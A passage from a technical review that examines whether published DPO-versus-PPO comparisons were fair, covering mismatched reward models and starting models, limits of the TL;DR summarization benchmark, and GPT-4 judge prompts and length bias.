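Ahmadian and colleagues' summarization results are also easier to compare fairly with the DPO paper's than Huang's 80% is, because they used GPT-4 and the same instruction to value precision and concision. PPO scored 67.6% in their experiment and 57% in the DPO paper. DPO also rose, from 61% to 66.6%, so part of the increase must come from differences in the models or the test. But PPO gained 10.6 points and DPO only 5.6, which erased DPO's lead. Since even the PPO in this experiment scored well below simpler online methods, the 57% from 2023 is best read as the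 score of one PPO run, and probably a mediocre one.

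## Were the reward model, data and starting model matched?

A comparison between two well-tuned runs can still be unfair if one has better inputs. DPO needs preference pairs and a starting model. PPO needs both, plus a reward model and prompts for the policy to answer. A difference in any of these inputs is a confound, meaning a difference other than the algorithm that could explain the result.

| Input | How it can distort the comparison | Which method it favours |
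|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | One arm trains on more pairs or cleaner ones | The arm with the better pairs |
| Models that wrote the pairs | The responses are unlike those the policy writes | Usually PPO, although its reward model also becomes less reliable |
| Reward model | It is small, overfitted or built on an unrelated model | DPO, which doesn't use one |
| Reward model | It is much larger than the policy, or has extra labels behind it | PPO |
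| Starting SFT model | The arms start from different models | The arm with the stronger start |
| Starting SFT model | Both arms start from a model that is far from the pairs | Usually PPO |
| Unlabelled prompts | PPO trains on prompts that have no preference labels | PPO |

The extra prompts are a confound if the question is which algorithm learns more from a fixed set of labels, because only PPO received them. For a developer choosing a method, though, the ability to use extra prompts is a real advantage of PPO, since prompts are cheap compared with human labels.

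### The inputs in the 2023 experiments

IMDb was the best matched of the three tasks. The SFT model wrote the responses in the preference pairs, so they resembled what both policies would write at the start of training. The reward model and the policy both started from GPT-2-large. Rafailov and colleagues trained the reward model for three epochs (passes over the data) and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy.

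On TL;DR, DPO and PPO started from the same model, but that model had not generated the responses in the preference pairs. Huang and colleagues counted 47 distinct pairings of source policies in the training data alone, whereas Rafailov and colleagues mention a single SFT model as the source. PPO also trained on unlabeled Reddit posts that DPO did not use. The mismatched pairs and the extra posts both probably helped PPO, so they are poor explanations for DPO's win. The reward model is a better candidate, because Rafailov and colleagues report neither its size nor its accuracy for this task.

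An unidentified large language model wrote both responses in each HH pair. Fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on only the preferred responses therefore brought DPO's reference model only partway toward that original model. The downloaded PPO model differed from the DPO model in size and starting point, and probably in its reward model as well. Best-of-128 was better matched because it sampled from the same fine-tuned model that DPO started from, but the paper again doesn't report the reward model's accuracy.

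### A PPO score is also a score for its reward model

PPO learns about the preference labels only through its reward model, so its win rate may be low because it failed to raise the reward model's score, or because it raised the score but the reward model had learned the wrong preferences.

Best-of-N can help separate these causes. If it does well and PPO does badly with the same reward model, the problem is probably the optimization. If both do badly, the problem may be the reward model. On TL;DR, DPO's best win rate was higher than both PPO's and best-of-N's, so a mediocre reward model may have limited both of those methods.

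Huang and colleagues measured how much reward models for the same task can vary by testing each model size on held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the labeller's choice gets the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Validation accuracy | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters | 0.628 | about 0.4 |
| 2.8B parameters | 0.669 | 0.726 |
| 6.9B parameters | 0.689 | 0.767 |

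These accuracies are modest partly because the test is hard. The validation pairs contain 241 pairings of source policies, compared with 47 in training, and the 1B model scored 0.508 on one batch, which is about chance.

The 1B reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5, 0.4, is strangely low. If GPT-3.5 matched the labellers on 65% of pairs and its mistakes were unrelated to the reward model's, the two would agree on about 54% of pairs. An agreement of 0.4 means that the 1B model's preferences ran systematically against GPT-3.5's, or that something went wrong in the measurement. If the figure is right, optimizing the 1B reward model successfully could easily lower a policy's win rate with a GPT judge. Two of the 1B PPO runs did end that way, with high reward and text without spaces.

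Huang and colleagues also tested how well DPO's implicit reward ranks the same pairs. They trained DPO with the same data, data order, learning rate and batch size as the reward models. The implicit reward had lower validation accuracy than the reward models at all three model sizes and with all four seeds.

They suspect several causes. A reward model's loss applies only at the end-of-text token, while DPO's applies to every token. A reward model can also change its score a lot through one added layer, but DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect. Their low $\beta$ of 0.05 makes this harder, because an implicit reward gap of 1 requires the log-ratios of the two responses to move 20 nats apart, compared with 2 nats at the $\beta$ of 0.5 that Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries.

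This is good evidence that an explicit reward model can learn more than DPO from identical pairs, but the same settings may not suit both methods equally well. The learning rate was three times the one in the DPO paper, and Lambert recalls that DPO needs an unusually low one. Accuracy at ranking pairs is also different from the quality of what a policy writes.

### Later findings on the reward model

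Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that PPO on the HH data was highly sensitive to overtraining of the reward model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model for one, two and three epochs. When it overfitted or became too confident, PPO tended to collapse into repeating high-reward tokens. They chose the first-epoch version, which was 72.1% accurate, and still had to search over KL penalties and learning rates to get a stable run.

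Overconfidence is harmful because it weakens the KL penalty. In the earlier example, two responses had a true reward gap of 1 and $\beta$ was 0.5, so the optimal policy multiplied the odds of the better response by 7.4. If an overconfident reward model inflates the gap to 3, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by about 400, the same as if $\beta$ were cut to a third. Two PPO runs with the same written settings can therefore differ greatly in how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy.

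Even a good reward model can become inaccurate during training, because the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the preference pairs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically retrained the reward model on the original pairs, without new labels, giving more weight to responses that the current policy would write. They tested this on TL;DR, using another reward model as the judge instead of humans. With Pythia 2.8B, DPO won 64.8% of comparisons against the reference summaries and ordinary PPO won 47.3%. Two rounds of retraining raised PPO's win rate to 75.4%, above DPO's.

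That result comes from a single seed, and besides changing the reward model, the method reset the critic and moved the reference model for the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a test on the 1B model, moving the reference raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% without any retraining, while the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain could therefore be obtained by loosening the KL penalty alone. The reweighting was also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair with a raw weight of a million counted at most about 1.4% more than a pair with a weight of 1. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain the rest of the gain, and retraining itself may have helped.

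The number of pairs matters too. Ackermann and colleagues found that DPO did better than the online methods when pairs were scarce, and worse when there were more. At least on this task, this counts against Swamy and colleagues' view that a separate reward model should need fewer pairs.

A high score on a reward-model benchmark does not guarantee a good PPO run. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models and used some of them for PPO. They found that results can fall significantly when the reward model and the policy were trained from different base models, even if the reward model ranks highly on the benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar gap between benchmark scores and results after reinforcement learning. In its experiments on a 7B policy, scores tended to rise through longer answers when the reward model was also 7B.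 With a 72B reward model, answer length was much more stable and the policy did better on a chat benchmark that adjusts for style.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a reason for the weak link between accuracy and results. Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do no harm to the policy or even help its training. Measures that account for harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak. So even if a PPO study reports its reward model's accuracy, readers can't be sure that the reward model was good enough.

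Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to keep the reward model matched to the policy throughout training. Their reward model receives the policy's internal activations as well as its text, and a small part of the model keeps training on pairs of the policy's own highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With RLOO, this raised the TL;DR win rate by 6.3%. The reward model labels the new pairs itself, so the method adds no information about what people want. The improvement is further evidence that a fixed reward model can limit an online method, though the experiments did not use PPO.

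### Why DPO depends on who wrote the pairs

In principle, DPO doesn't need response pairs written by its own starting model, because under the Bradley–Terry model a label depends only on the two responses the labeller saw, regardless of their source.

When the number of pairs is limited, however, their source matters a great deal. Suppose the policy would write each response in a pair with a probability of one in a billion. DPO can fit the label by making one response ten times as likely as the other, which directly changes almost nothing that users will see. Any effect on the policy's usual responses is indirect and occurs because the same network produces all responses. PPO updates the policy using text it actually produces, though the reward model may have learned from pairs that the policy is just as unlikely to write.

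Xu, Ye and colleagues express the difference in upper bounds on how much true reward each method can lose. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

$$\text{PPO:}\quad \beta + \sqrt{\tfrac{v}{n}} + \tfrac{v}{n} + \lVert \hat r - r^*\rVert$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad e^{-c/\beta} + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\tfrac{v}{n}} + \Big\lVert \tfrac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\Big\rVert$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, and $c$ is a constant. The last term in PPO's bound is the error of the learned reward $\hat r$ against the true reward $r^*$. The last term in DPO's bound compares its reference model $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model that generated the pairs. The bounds assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, among other conditions. Because they are worst-case bounds, they show which errors can hurt each method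 but not which method will do better.

### The three-action example

Xu and colleagues use a tiny example to argue that DPO has a weakness PPO lacks. Suppose a policy can give only three responses. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never gives $y_3$. The data consist of one pair, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. If the policy gives $y_1$ with probability $a$ and $y_2$ with probability $b$, the DPO loss is

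$$\log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

This is smallest when $b$ is zero, for any positive $a$, and the formula doesn't include $y_3$. A policy that gives $y_1$ 10% of the time and $y_3$ 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives $y_1$. PPO's optimal policy can't give $y_3$, because the KL penalty is infinite for any response that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

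However, the example violates an assumption of DPO's theory. Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO can represent every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, but their theorem assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Ordinary language models do this, as Ackermann and colleagues note, because the softmax that produces their token probabilities never outputs exactly zero.

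If $y_3$ instead has a reference probability of 0.01 and the other two have 0.495 each, the DPO loss is the same as before, so the bad policy still minimizes it. But PPO can now reach that policy too. A single pair provides no information about $y_3$, so the reward model's score for it is a guess. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a very low score for $y_2$, PPO's optimum is the 10%/90% policy if the reward model scores $y_3$ 0.61 higher than $y_1$. If it scores them equally, the optimum gives $y_1$ 98% of the time and $y_3$ 2%.

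More generally, when every probability is positive, any policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the reward model can represent any reward function, the two methods can reach the same set of policies, which contradicts the claim that one set is a proper subset of the other.

The methods still differ in how they treat responses outside the data, because PPO has a check on them that the DPO loss lacks. PPO sometimes samples $y_3$ and applies a penalty if its probability has risen, so the probability can rise a lot only if the reward model makes a mistake.

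Training will not necessarily find a bad minimum, though. Suppose the policy is a table with a separate adjustable score for each response, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Each DPO update raises the score of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leaves that of $y_3$ unchanged. If training starts from the reference model with 0.01 on $y_3$, the probability of $y_3$ only falls. If the losing response $y_2$ instead starts at 0.8 and the other two at 0.1 each, the updates take probability from $y_2$ faster than $y_1$ gains it, and $y_3$ rises to about 0.15 before it falls. In a neural network, shared parameters can also raise the probability of $y_3$.

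In a toy experiment with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from exploiting them. The experiment confirms that DPO can cause such a rise, but it can't show how often this happens in language models.

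### Changing the starting model

Xu and colleagues then tested the effect of the starting model on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In each pair, they preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their first starting model was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. For the second, they fine-tuned that model further on the safe responses in SafeRLHF, which brought it closer to the preference pairs. They scored the results with evaluation models that were not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to a model released by the creators of the dataset.

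| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| First starting model, no preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO from the first starting model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO from the second starting model | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO from the first starting model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO from the second starting model | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
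| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The new starting model raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points and left PPO's almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's improvement to the closer match between the model and the preference pairs. That is plausible, but the extra fine-tuning used only safe responses, so it probably also made the starting model safer. Elsewhere they list a Llama 2 SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1%. If this is the second starting model, DPO began about 10 points higher than it did with the first.

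PPO's safety rate was stable, but at 99.5% it had almost no room to improve. Its helpfulness rose by 2.78, slightly more than DPO's gain of 2.57. On this evidence, both methods benefit from a starting model that suits the data, so giving the better one to only one method, whether DPO or PPO, would make a comparison unfair.

The choice of pairs mattered at least as much for DPO. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe improved both safety and helpfulness, perhaps because the model was no longer trained to favour one unsafe response over another. Also removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised safety further, but discarded the examples from which the model learned to be helpful.

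Iterative DPO addresses the mismatch more directly. In each round, the current model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. On SafeRLHF, the resulting model matched PPO's safety rate but was far less helpful. On the HH dialogues, iterative DPO reached a reward of 0.678, so fresh pairs and a reward model closed a little over 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO.

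## How far do results on short summaries carry?

Comparing two runs with well-matched inputs gives a fair result for one task, but the algorithm that loses there may win on another. This matters for the 2023 results because TL;DR was the only task on which Rafailov and colleagues trained both policies themselves on human preferences. Many later comparisons also rely on TL;DR.

### Why researchers keep using TL;DR

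Reddit users label a brief summary of their own long post "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read". In 2020, an OpenAI team filtered a collection of these posts, gathered human preferences between machine-written summaries, and released both datasets.

Huang and colleagues explain that summaries are appealing to study because they are short and a bad one usually has an obvious fault, such as a wrong fact, a missing point or an invented detail. A general assistant is much harder to judge, since one of its replies might contain 800 lines of code. Short texts also reduce the compute needed for training, especially for PPO.

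The data contain 116,722 posts with reference summaries for supervised fine-tuning and 92,858 preference pairs for training. The reference summaries have at most 48 GPT-2 tokens. The summaries in the preference pairs have no such cap and run to 169 tokens, though the median is 32 for chosen summaries and 30 for rejected ones. Preference training can therefore teach a policy to write longer summaries than any it saw during fine-tuning.

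Researchers still use the summarization task. Xu, Ye and colleagues tested their 2025 method on TL;DR and HH, and *GVPO++* (2026) compares a new algorithm with DPO by following the DPO paper's summarization set-up.

### What the task leaves out

Every TL;DR prompt asks for the same thing, and the post contains all the information needed. The task doesn't test whether a model can follow detailed instructions, recall facts, refuse a dangerous request or keep track of a long conversation. It also requires very little writing. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, give average lengths for four datasets:

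| Dataset | Task | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Summarize a Reddit post | 325 | 35 |
| HH | Reply to a user | 160 | 83 |
| WebGPT | Answer a factual question | 49 | 149 |
| APPS | Write a program | 453 | 203 |

Length matters because the reward model gives one score for a whole response, and PPO has to divide the credit among its tokens. Chai and colleagues studied a version of PPO that treats several consecutive tokens as a single decision. The reward-model score was highest on TL;DR when the entire summary counted as one decision, and on HH when each decision covered ten tokens. Assigning credit within a response therefore seems to matter little for 35-token summaries, so TL;DR results can't show how well PPO does it in long responses. DPO has a similar problem because one label covers every token in a response, and TL;DR is a poor test of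 that too.

Summaries may favour online methods such as PPO because they are easy to judge. Swamy and colleagues expect online methods to do best where judging a response is simpler than writing one, and their evidence comes mainly from TL;DR. They used the DPO loss in both arms, so the optimizer could not explain any difference, and started both from the same SFT model. The offline arm trained on human preference pairs. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same human pairs ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. The online arm won clearly, even though the team had tuned offline DPO extensively. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

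If they are right, TL;DR should favour PPO more than a task where quality is hard to judge would. That makes DPO's 2023 win on TL;DR more surprising, and a weak PPO run is one obvious explanation. A win for online methods on TL;DR also may not carry over to tasks such as open-ended advice. The gap can be very large on code, which is easy to check by running it. Xu, Fu and colleagues reported that PPO solved 22.4% of CodeContest problems and DPO none, which *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) attributes to PPO's better use of token-level information.

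### What a win over a Reddit user's summary measures

The reference summaries vary in quality because Reddit users wrote them for other forum users, not for a benchmark. Huang and colleagues reproduce one that begins "long relationship; fell in love with another person; admitted it". A model that imitated such summaries perfectly would score 50%, so a higher score means the judge finds the model's summaries better than the typical poster's.

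A reader who wants to know which of two models is better has to infer it from two separate scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the inference is simple. If models A and B beat the reference with probabilities $w_A$ and $w_B$, the odds that A beats B are

$$\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \frac{w_A/(1-w_A)}{w_B/(1-w_B)}$$

DPO's 61% and PPO's 57% imply that DPO would win about 54% of direct comparisons. DPO won somewhat more, 58%, in the small human study, though its summaries there were sampled at a slightly higher temperature.

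When win rates are close to 100%, the same formula turns small gaps into large ones. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter model summarise news articles, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to favour these summaries over the original references. When they tested the trained models on Reddit posts, supervised fine-tuning won 95.7% of comparisons with the references and DPO won 95.8%. Two other offline methods, KTO and ORPO, won 95.4% and 96.8%. The 1.4-point gap between KTO and ORPO implies that ORPO would win about 59% of direct comparisons between them. Near a 50% win rate, the same gap would imply only about 51%.

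Such a difference is also hard to detect. Even 1,000 posts per model would not reliably separate win rates of 95.4% and 96.8%, whereas 300 direct comparisons would usually reveal a 59% preference. Most comparisons with a weak reference do little to distinguish the models, because the summary nearly always wins whichever model wrote it. The formula also assumes that one quality score per summary explains all the judge's choices. But two summaries may both beat a careless reference and still differ in some detail, such as a subtle factual error, that the judge would notice only when comparing them with each other.

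The 2023 scores were far from this ceiling, so a weak reference probably didn't hide a large difference between DPO and PPO. Weak references are a bigger problem for later studies, whose models beat the references much more often.

### The transfer test on news articles

Rafailov and colleagues tested the same two policies on CNN/DailyMail without further training, using the sampling temperatures that had worked best on Reddit. GPT-4 judged the summaries with the same prompt, except that "news article" replaced "forum post". At temperature 0, the win rate was 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. By the odds formula, these rates imply that DPO would win about 62% of direct comparisons, a larger lead than on Reddit.

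This result comes from the same trained policies as the first, so it isn't an independent win for DPO. If a bad learning rate or a poor reward model had weakened the PPO policy on Reddit posts, the same weakness could easily appear on news. The test compares how two particular networks handle unfamiliar input, and a better-trained PPO policy might have handled it quite differently. The new task is also close to the old one. The articles are longer, averaging 760 tokens against 310 for the Reddit posts by Karouzos and colleagues' count, but the model still has to write a short summary of a text.

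Rafailov and colleagues called the result initial evidence that DPO can generalize about as well as PPO, even without the unlabelled Reddit posts that PPO also trained on. Those extra posts probably gave PPO only a small advantage. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training data for online DPO by adding posts from the SFT dataset, its win rate on TL;DR barely changed.

### The same code on summaries and dialogue

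A better test of generality is to train a new model with each algorithm on each task. Chai and colleagues did this for TL;DR and HH with Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, using one software package throughout. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model on each task. The table gives average reward-model scores on held-out prompts. These scores are comparable only within a column.

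| Training | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −0.64 | 0.13 |
| DPO | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| RLOO | 0.81 | not run |
| PPO | 0.83 | 1.31 |
| PPO with five-token decisions | 1.40 | 1.55 |

PPO leads DPO on both summaries and HH dialogue. Yet Chai and colleagues write that DPO outperformed PPO on HH, presumably because GPT-4 preferred DPO's replies more often. On that reading, DPO did worse than PPO on summaries but better on dialogue, though the HH result depends on which judge one trusts.

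Neither the reward model's scores nor GPT-4's judgments settle whether DPO or PPO is better here. PPO appears to have been trained to maximize this same reward model's scores, which gives it an advantage that may have little to do with quality. PPO was not trained on GPT-4's judgments, but GPT-4 judged only 50 prompts. The 95% margin of error on a win rate is therefore about 14 points either way, so a modest lead for DPO could easily be chance.

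Chai and colleagues also used different $\beta$ values for DPO on the two tasks, 0.1 for TL;DR and 0.01 for HH, while PPO's KL coefficient stayed at 0.05. DPO was therefore much freer to move away from its reference model on HH, which could explain part of any improvement there. On both tasks, DPO's learning rate was a fifth of the one Rafailov and colleagues used, so it may have trained too little on TL;DR. The PPO arm looks sounder than the one in Ahmadian's experiments because it kept up with RLOO, but the five-token version scored higher, so PPO still had room to improve.

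### Two base models and four kinds of prompt

Karouzos and colleagues ran a broader comparison, training Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on two tasks. One was TL;DR, with CNN/DailyMail as the transfer test. The other was answering questions from Reddit's AskEngineers forum, with the cooking forum AskCulinary as the transfer test. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, compared each output with the reference summary or the answer Reddit users had preferred. The results below are for models that were both fine-tuned and preference-trained on the original task. GRPO is an online method without a critic that, much like RLOO, scores each response against others to the same prompt.

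| Base model | Test prompts | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TL;DR | 59.6% | 89.9% | 44.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama | CNN/DailyMail | 36.1% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Llama | AskEngineers | 60.7% | 60.7% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| Llama | AskCulinary | 60.1% | 61.5% | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| OLMo | TL;DR | 43.1% | 40.7% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| OLMo | CNN/DailyMail | 39.0% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 42.8% |
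| OLMo | AskEngineers | 61.3% | 60.3% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| OLMo | AskCulinary | 64.4% | 57.5% | 58.2% | 58.3% |

DPO beats PPO in three rows, loses in four and ties in one. The two largest gaps are both on TL;DR, the task that most comparisons use. DPO leads there by 45.6 points with Llama but trails by 7.5 with OLMo, so changing the base model was enough to reverse the result.

Of the results here, those on news come closest to repeating the 2023 transfer test with new training runs. DPO's 10-point lead from that test doesn't reappear. PPO leads by 1.6 points when both methods use Llama, and the two are level when they use OLMo.

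Karouzos and colleagues conclude that PPO does poorly on the original task but generalizes well, because with Llama it scored 15 points higher on news than on Reddit posts. This seems too generous, because PPO's Reddit score was 15 points below that of the SFT model it started from, and a model can always narrow or reverse its generalization gap by getting worse on the original task. On the news articles, DPO, PPO and GRPO scored within 1.6 points of each other, and all three improved greatly on the SFT model.

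The PPO arm has some of the weaknesses found in earlier studies. It used batches of 64 and a $\lambda$ of 0.9, and it may have left dropout on, since the shared settings include it. GRPO beat PPO by 18 points on TL;DR with Llama, so a better online baseline was available. The paper also gives PPO's KL coefficient as 0.01 in the main text and 0.10 in the appendix, and DPO's learning rate as both $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, so it is unclear how strongly the penalty restrained PPO or which learning rate DPO used.

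DPO's results with OLMo are just as erratic. After fine-tuning on Reddit summaries alone, DPO scored 40.7% on TL;DR, slightly below the base model's 41.8%. When Karouzos and colleagues added news summaries to the fine-tuning data and kept the same preference pairs, DPO scored 87.8% and PPO 46.3%. Before preference training, the two SFT models had scored 43.1% and 41.5%, so the second did not start out as a better summarizer. Most likely, DPO training barely worked in the first experiment but did work in the second. The team would have reported a win for PPO with OLMo if they had run only the first experiment, and a win for DPO by more than 40 points if they had run only the second.

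The question-answering results are weak evidence about either algorithm. No method beat its own SFT model by more than two points on either forum, and with OLMo on cooking questions, all three did worse than the SFT model. The judge also agreed with individual human annotators on only 62% to 80% of the pairs where the annotators had a preference, which is too noisy to conclude much from gaps of a few points. Answers were short here too, limited to 128 tokens.

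Both base models are similar in size, so these experiments can't show how scale affects the ranking. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared algorithms under controlled conditions at several sizes and found that some rankings reversed between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The 2023 TL;DR result comes from a single 6-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show whether DPO would keep its lead at other sizes.

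## What the GPT-4 judge rewarded, and how many comparisons it made

The DPO paper's results on summaries and dialogue, including the 61% to 57% result on Reddit summaries, depend on what GPT-4 preferred and how many responses it compared.

### Two judge prompts with different winners

Rafailov and colleagues used one version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0314, for every comparison. For summaries, GPT-4 received a Reddit post and two summaries labelled A and B, wrote one sentence comparing them, and then named the better one. The summaries appeared in random order each time. Language-model judges can favour a response because of its position, and random order stops this from helping one method more than the other.

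GPT-4 judged the summaries using two different prompts. With the simple prompt, it had to pick the summary that better covered the most important points. The concise prompt added that the summary should leave out unimportant details and that "a good summary is both precise and concise".

They tested both prompts against human raters. Each comparison paired a summary from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting, with one from DPO at temperature 0.25, the SFT model at 0.25, or PPO at 1.0. They chose these three to cover a wide range of quality.

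| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, human raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement between humans and simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between humans and concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two humans | 65% | – | 87% |

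PPO beats DPO when GPT-4 judges their summaries with the simple prompt, but loses when it judges the same summaries with the concise one. Rafailov and colleagues say they tried the concise prompt because, with the simple one, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They then used the concise prompt for their main results, including the 61% and 57% win rates.

This was a reasonable choice, since the concise prompt came closer to the human win rate for both DPO and the SFT model, but the human study is the only reason to prefer it. On individual pairs of DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 67% of judgments with the concise prompt and 70% with the simple prompt, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The concise prompt was better only at matching the overall win rate, which two judges can share while disagreeing about many of the pairs.

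### On summaries, the bias seems to have helped PPO

GPT-4 tends to favour long responses, but on TL;DR this bias seems to have hidden part of DPO's 2023 lead over PPO rather than created it. Asking the judge to consider concision raised DPO's win rate against PPO by 7 points and the SFT model's by 5, as one would expect if PPO's summaries were longer or more repetitive.

Rafailov and colleagues don't report average summary lengths, so the averages can't be compared directly. They print three pairs of summaries, in which DPO's have 33, 22 and 39 words and PPO's have 48, 39 and 36, but three examples picked for a paper are weak evidence about average length. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary in all three cases. One of the PPO summaries contains three slightly different versions of the same question, about what the writer can do to make their parents happy, and another ends in a long string of full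 stops.

The SFT comparison is better evidence. Human raters preferred the SFT model's summary to PPO's 43% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 32% of the time, even with the concise prompt. The humans and GPT-4 disagreed on 21% of 122 judgments, or about 26. Since the win rates differ by 11 points, GPT-4 must have preferred PPO's summary in about 20 of those 26. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The concise prompt therefore probably left some of the bias towards PPO in place, although we can't tell from these numbers whether length caused it.

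In the same column, the 95% interval around 43%, based on 122 judgments, runs from about 34% to 52%. That range includes 50%, so people did not clearly prefer the PPO baseline's summaries to those of a model with no preference training. This fits the other signs that the PPO run was mediocre.

### Dialogue without a request for concision

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which response to the user's query was more helpful. Although they had seen GPT-4 favor padded summaries, they did not mention length in the dialogue prompt. Treating the two tasks differently is partly justified, because a summary should be short and a helpful answer may need detail. But they also ran no human study on dialogue, so nobody checked whether GPT-4 overvalued long replies on this task.

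In the first of the four dialogue judgments the paper prints, a user asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The reply in the dataset is under 50 words and asks what the user wants to write about. DPO's reply is about 210 words and was cut off at the maximum length. It falsely describes African Americans as the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States at the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's reply for its more detailed information and didn't mention the error.

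In the second example, a user asked for a billionaire's home address. DPO refused, the dataset reply gave general facts about the family, and GPT-4 chose the refusal because it respected privacy. That choice is sensible, but it doesn't clearly show which reply was more helpful.

GPT-4 preferred the dataset reply in the other two. One query asked what brought the United States into the Second World War. DPO's long answer again ran into the length limit and included an invented strategy. GPT-4 was right to reject it. But it also called the dataset reply accurate, although that reply put the attack on Pearl Harbor a month before the country officially entered the war. Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack.

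The last query was "what is 7 plus 2". DPO answered nine, then rambled about a made-up method of memorizing numbers. The dataset reply was "11". GPT-4 chose "11", calling it direct and accurate, and marked DPO's answer incorrect. Its explanation matches the one for the Pearl Harbor question word for word, so either GPT-4 produced a stock sentence or the paper repeats a line by mistake. Rafailov and colleagues flag the arithmetic error themselves.

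GPT-4 chose the shorter reply in the arithmetic case, so it wasn't judging on length alone. But two of the four DPO replies ran until they hit the length limit, and in the essay case GPT-4 preferred the more detailed reply despite a glaring falsehood. The baseline replies in this dataset average about 80 tokens. If DPO usually wrote much more than that, length may explain some of its win rate on dialogue.

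### PPO lengthens responses too

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed early study of length in PPO. It reports the average output length of 7-billion-parameter Llama models before and after PPO training on three datasets, and an appendix reports the same for DPO.

| Dataset | Source of preferences | SFT model | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: long answers to questions | Human labels | 100 tokens | 230 | 164 |
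| Stack: technical questions | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD: dialogue | Automatic labels | 59 | 94 | 68 |

Both methods made every model's outputs longer, and PPO added more length than DPO in every row. The Stack row is weak evidence because sampling was limited to about 256 tokens, and most outputs must have reached that limit. The difference between the methods is large on WebGPT and RLCD. But Singhal and colleagues don't report $\beta$ for their DPO runs, and DPO's output length depends heavily on $\beta$, so the table doesn't show that PPO always produces longer outputs than DPO.

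"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" measured how much of PPO's higher reward came from length alone. It sorted outputs into groups by length, each spanning 20 tokens, and compared the reward before and after training within each group. If PPO had improved the content, outputs of the same length should have scored higher after training. These within-group gains made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

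They then replaced the reward model with a formula that contains no information about quality. For a target length $L$, the reward was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

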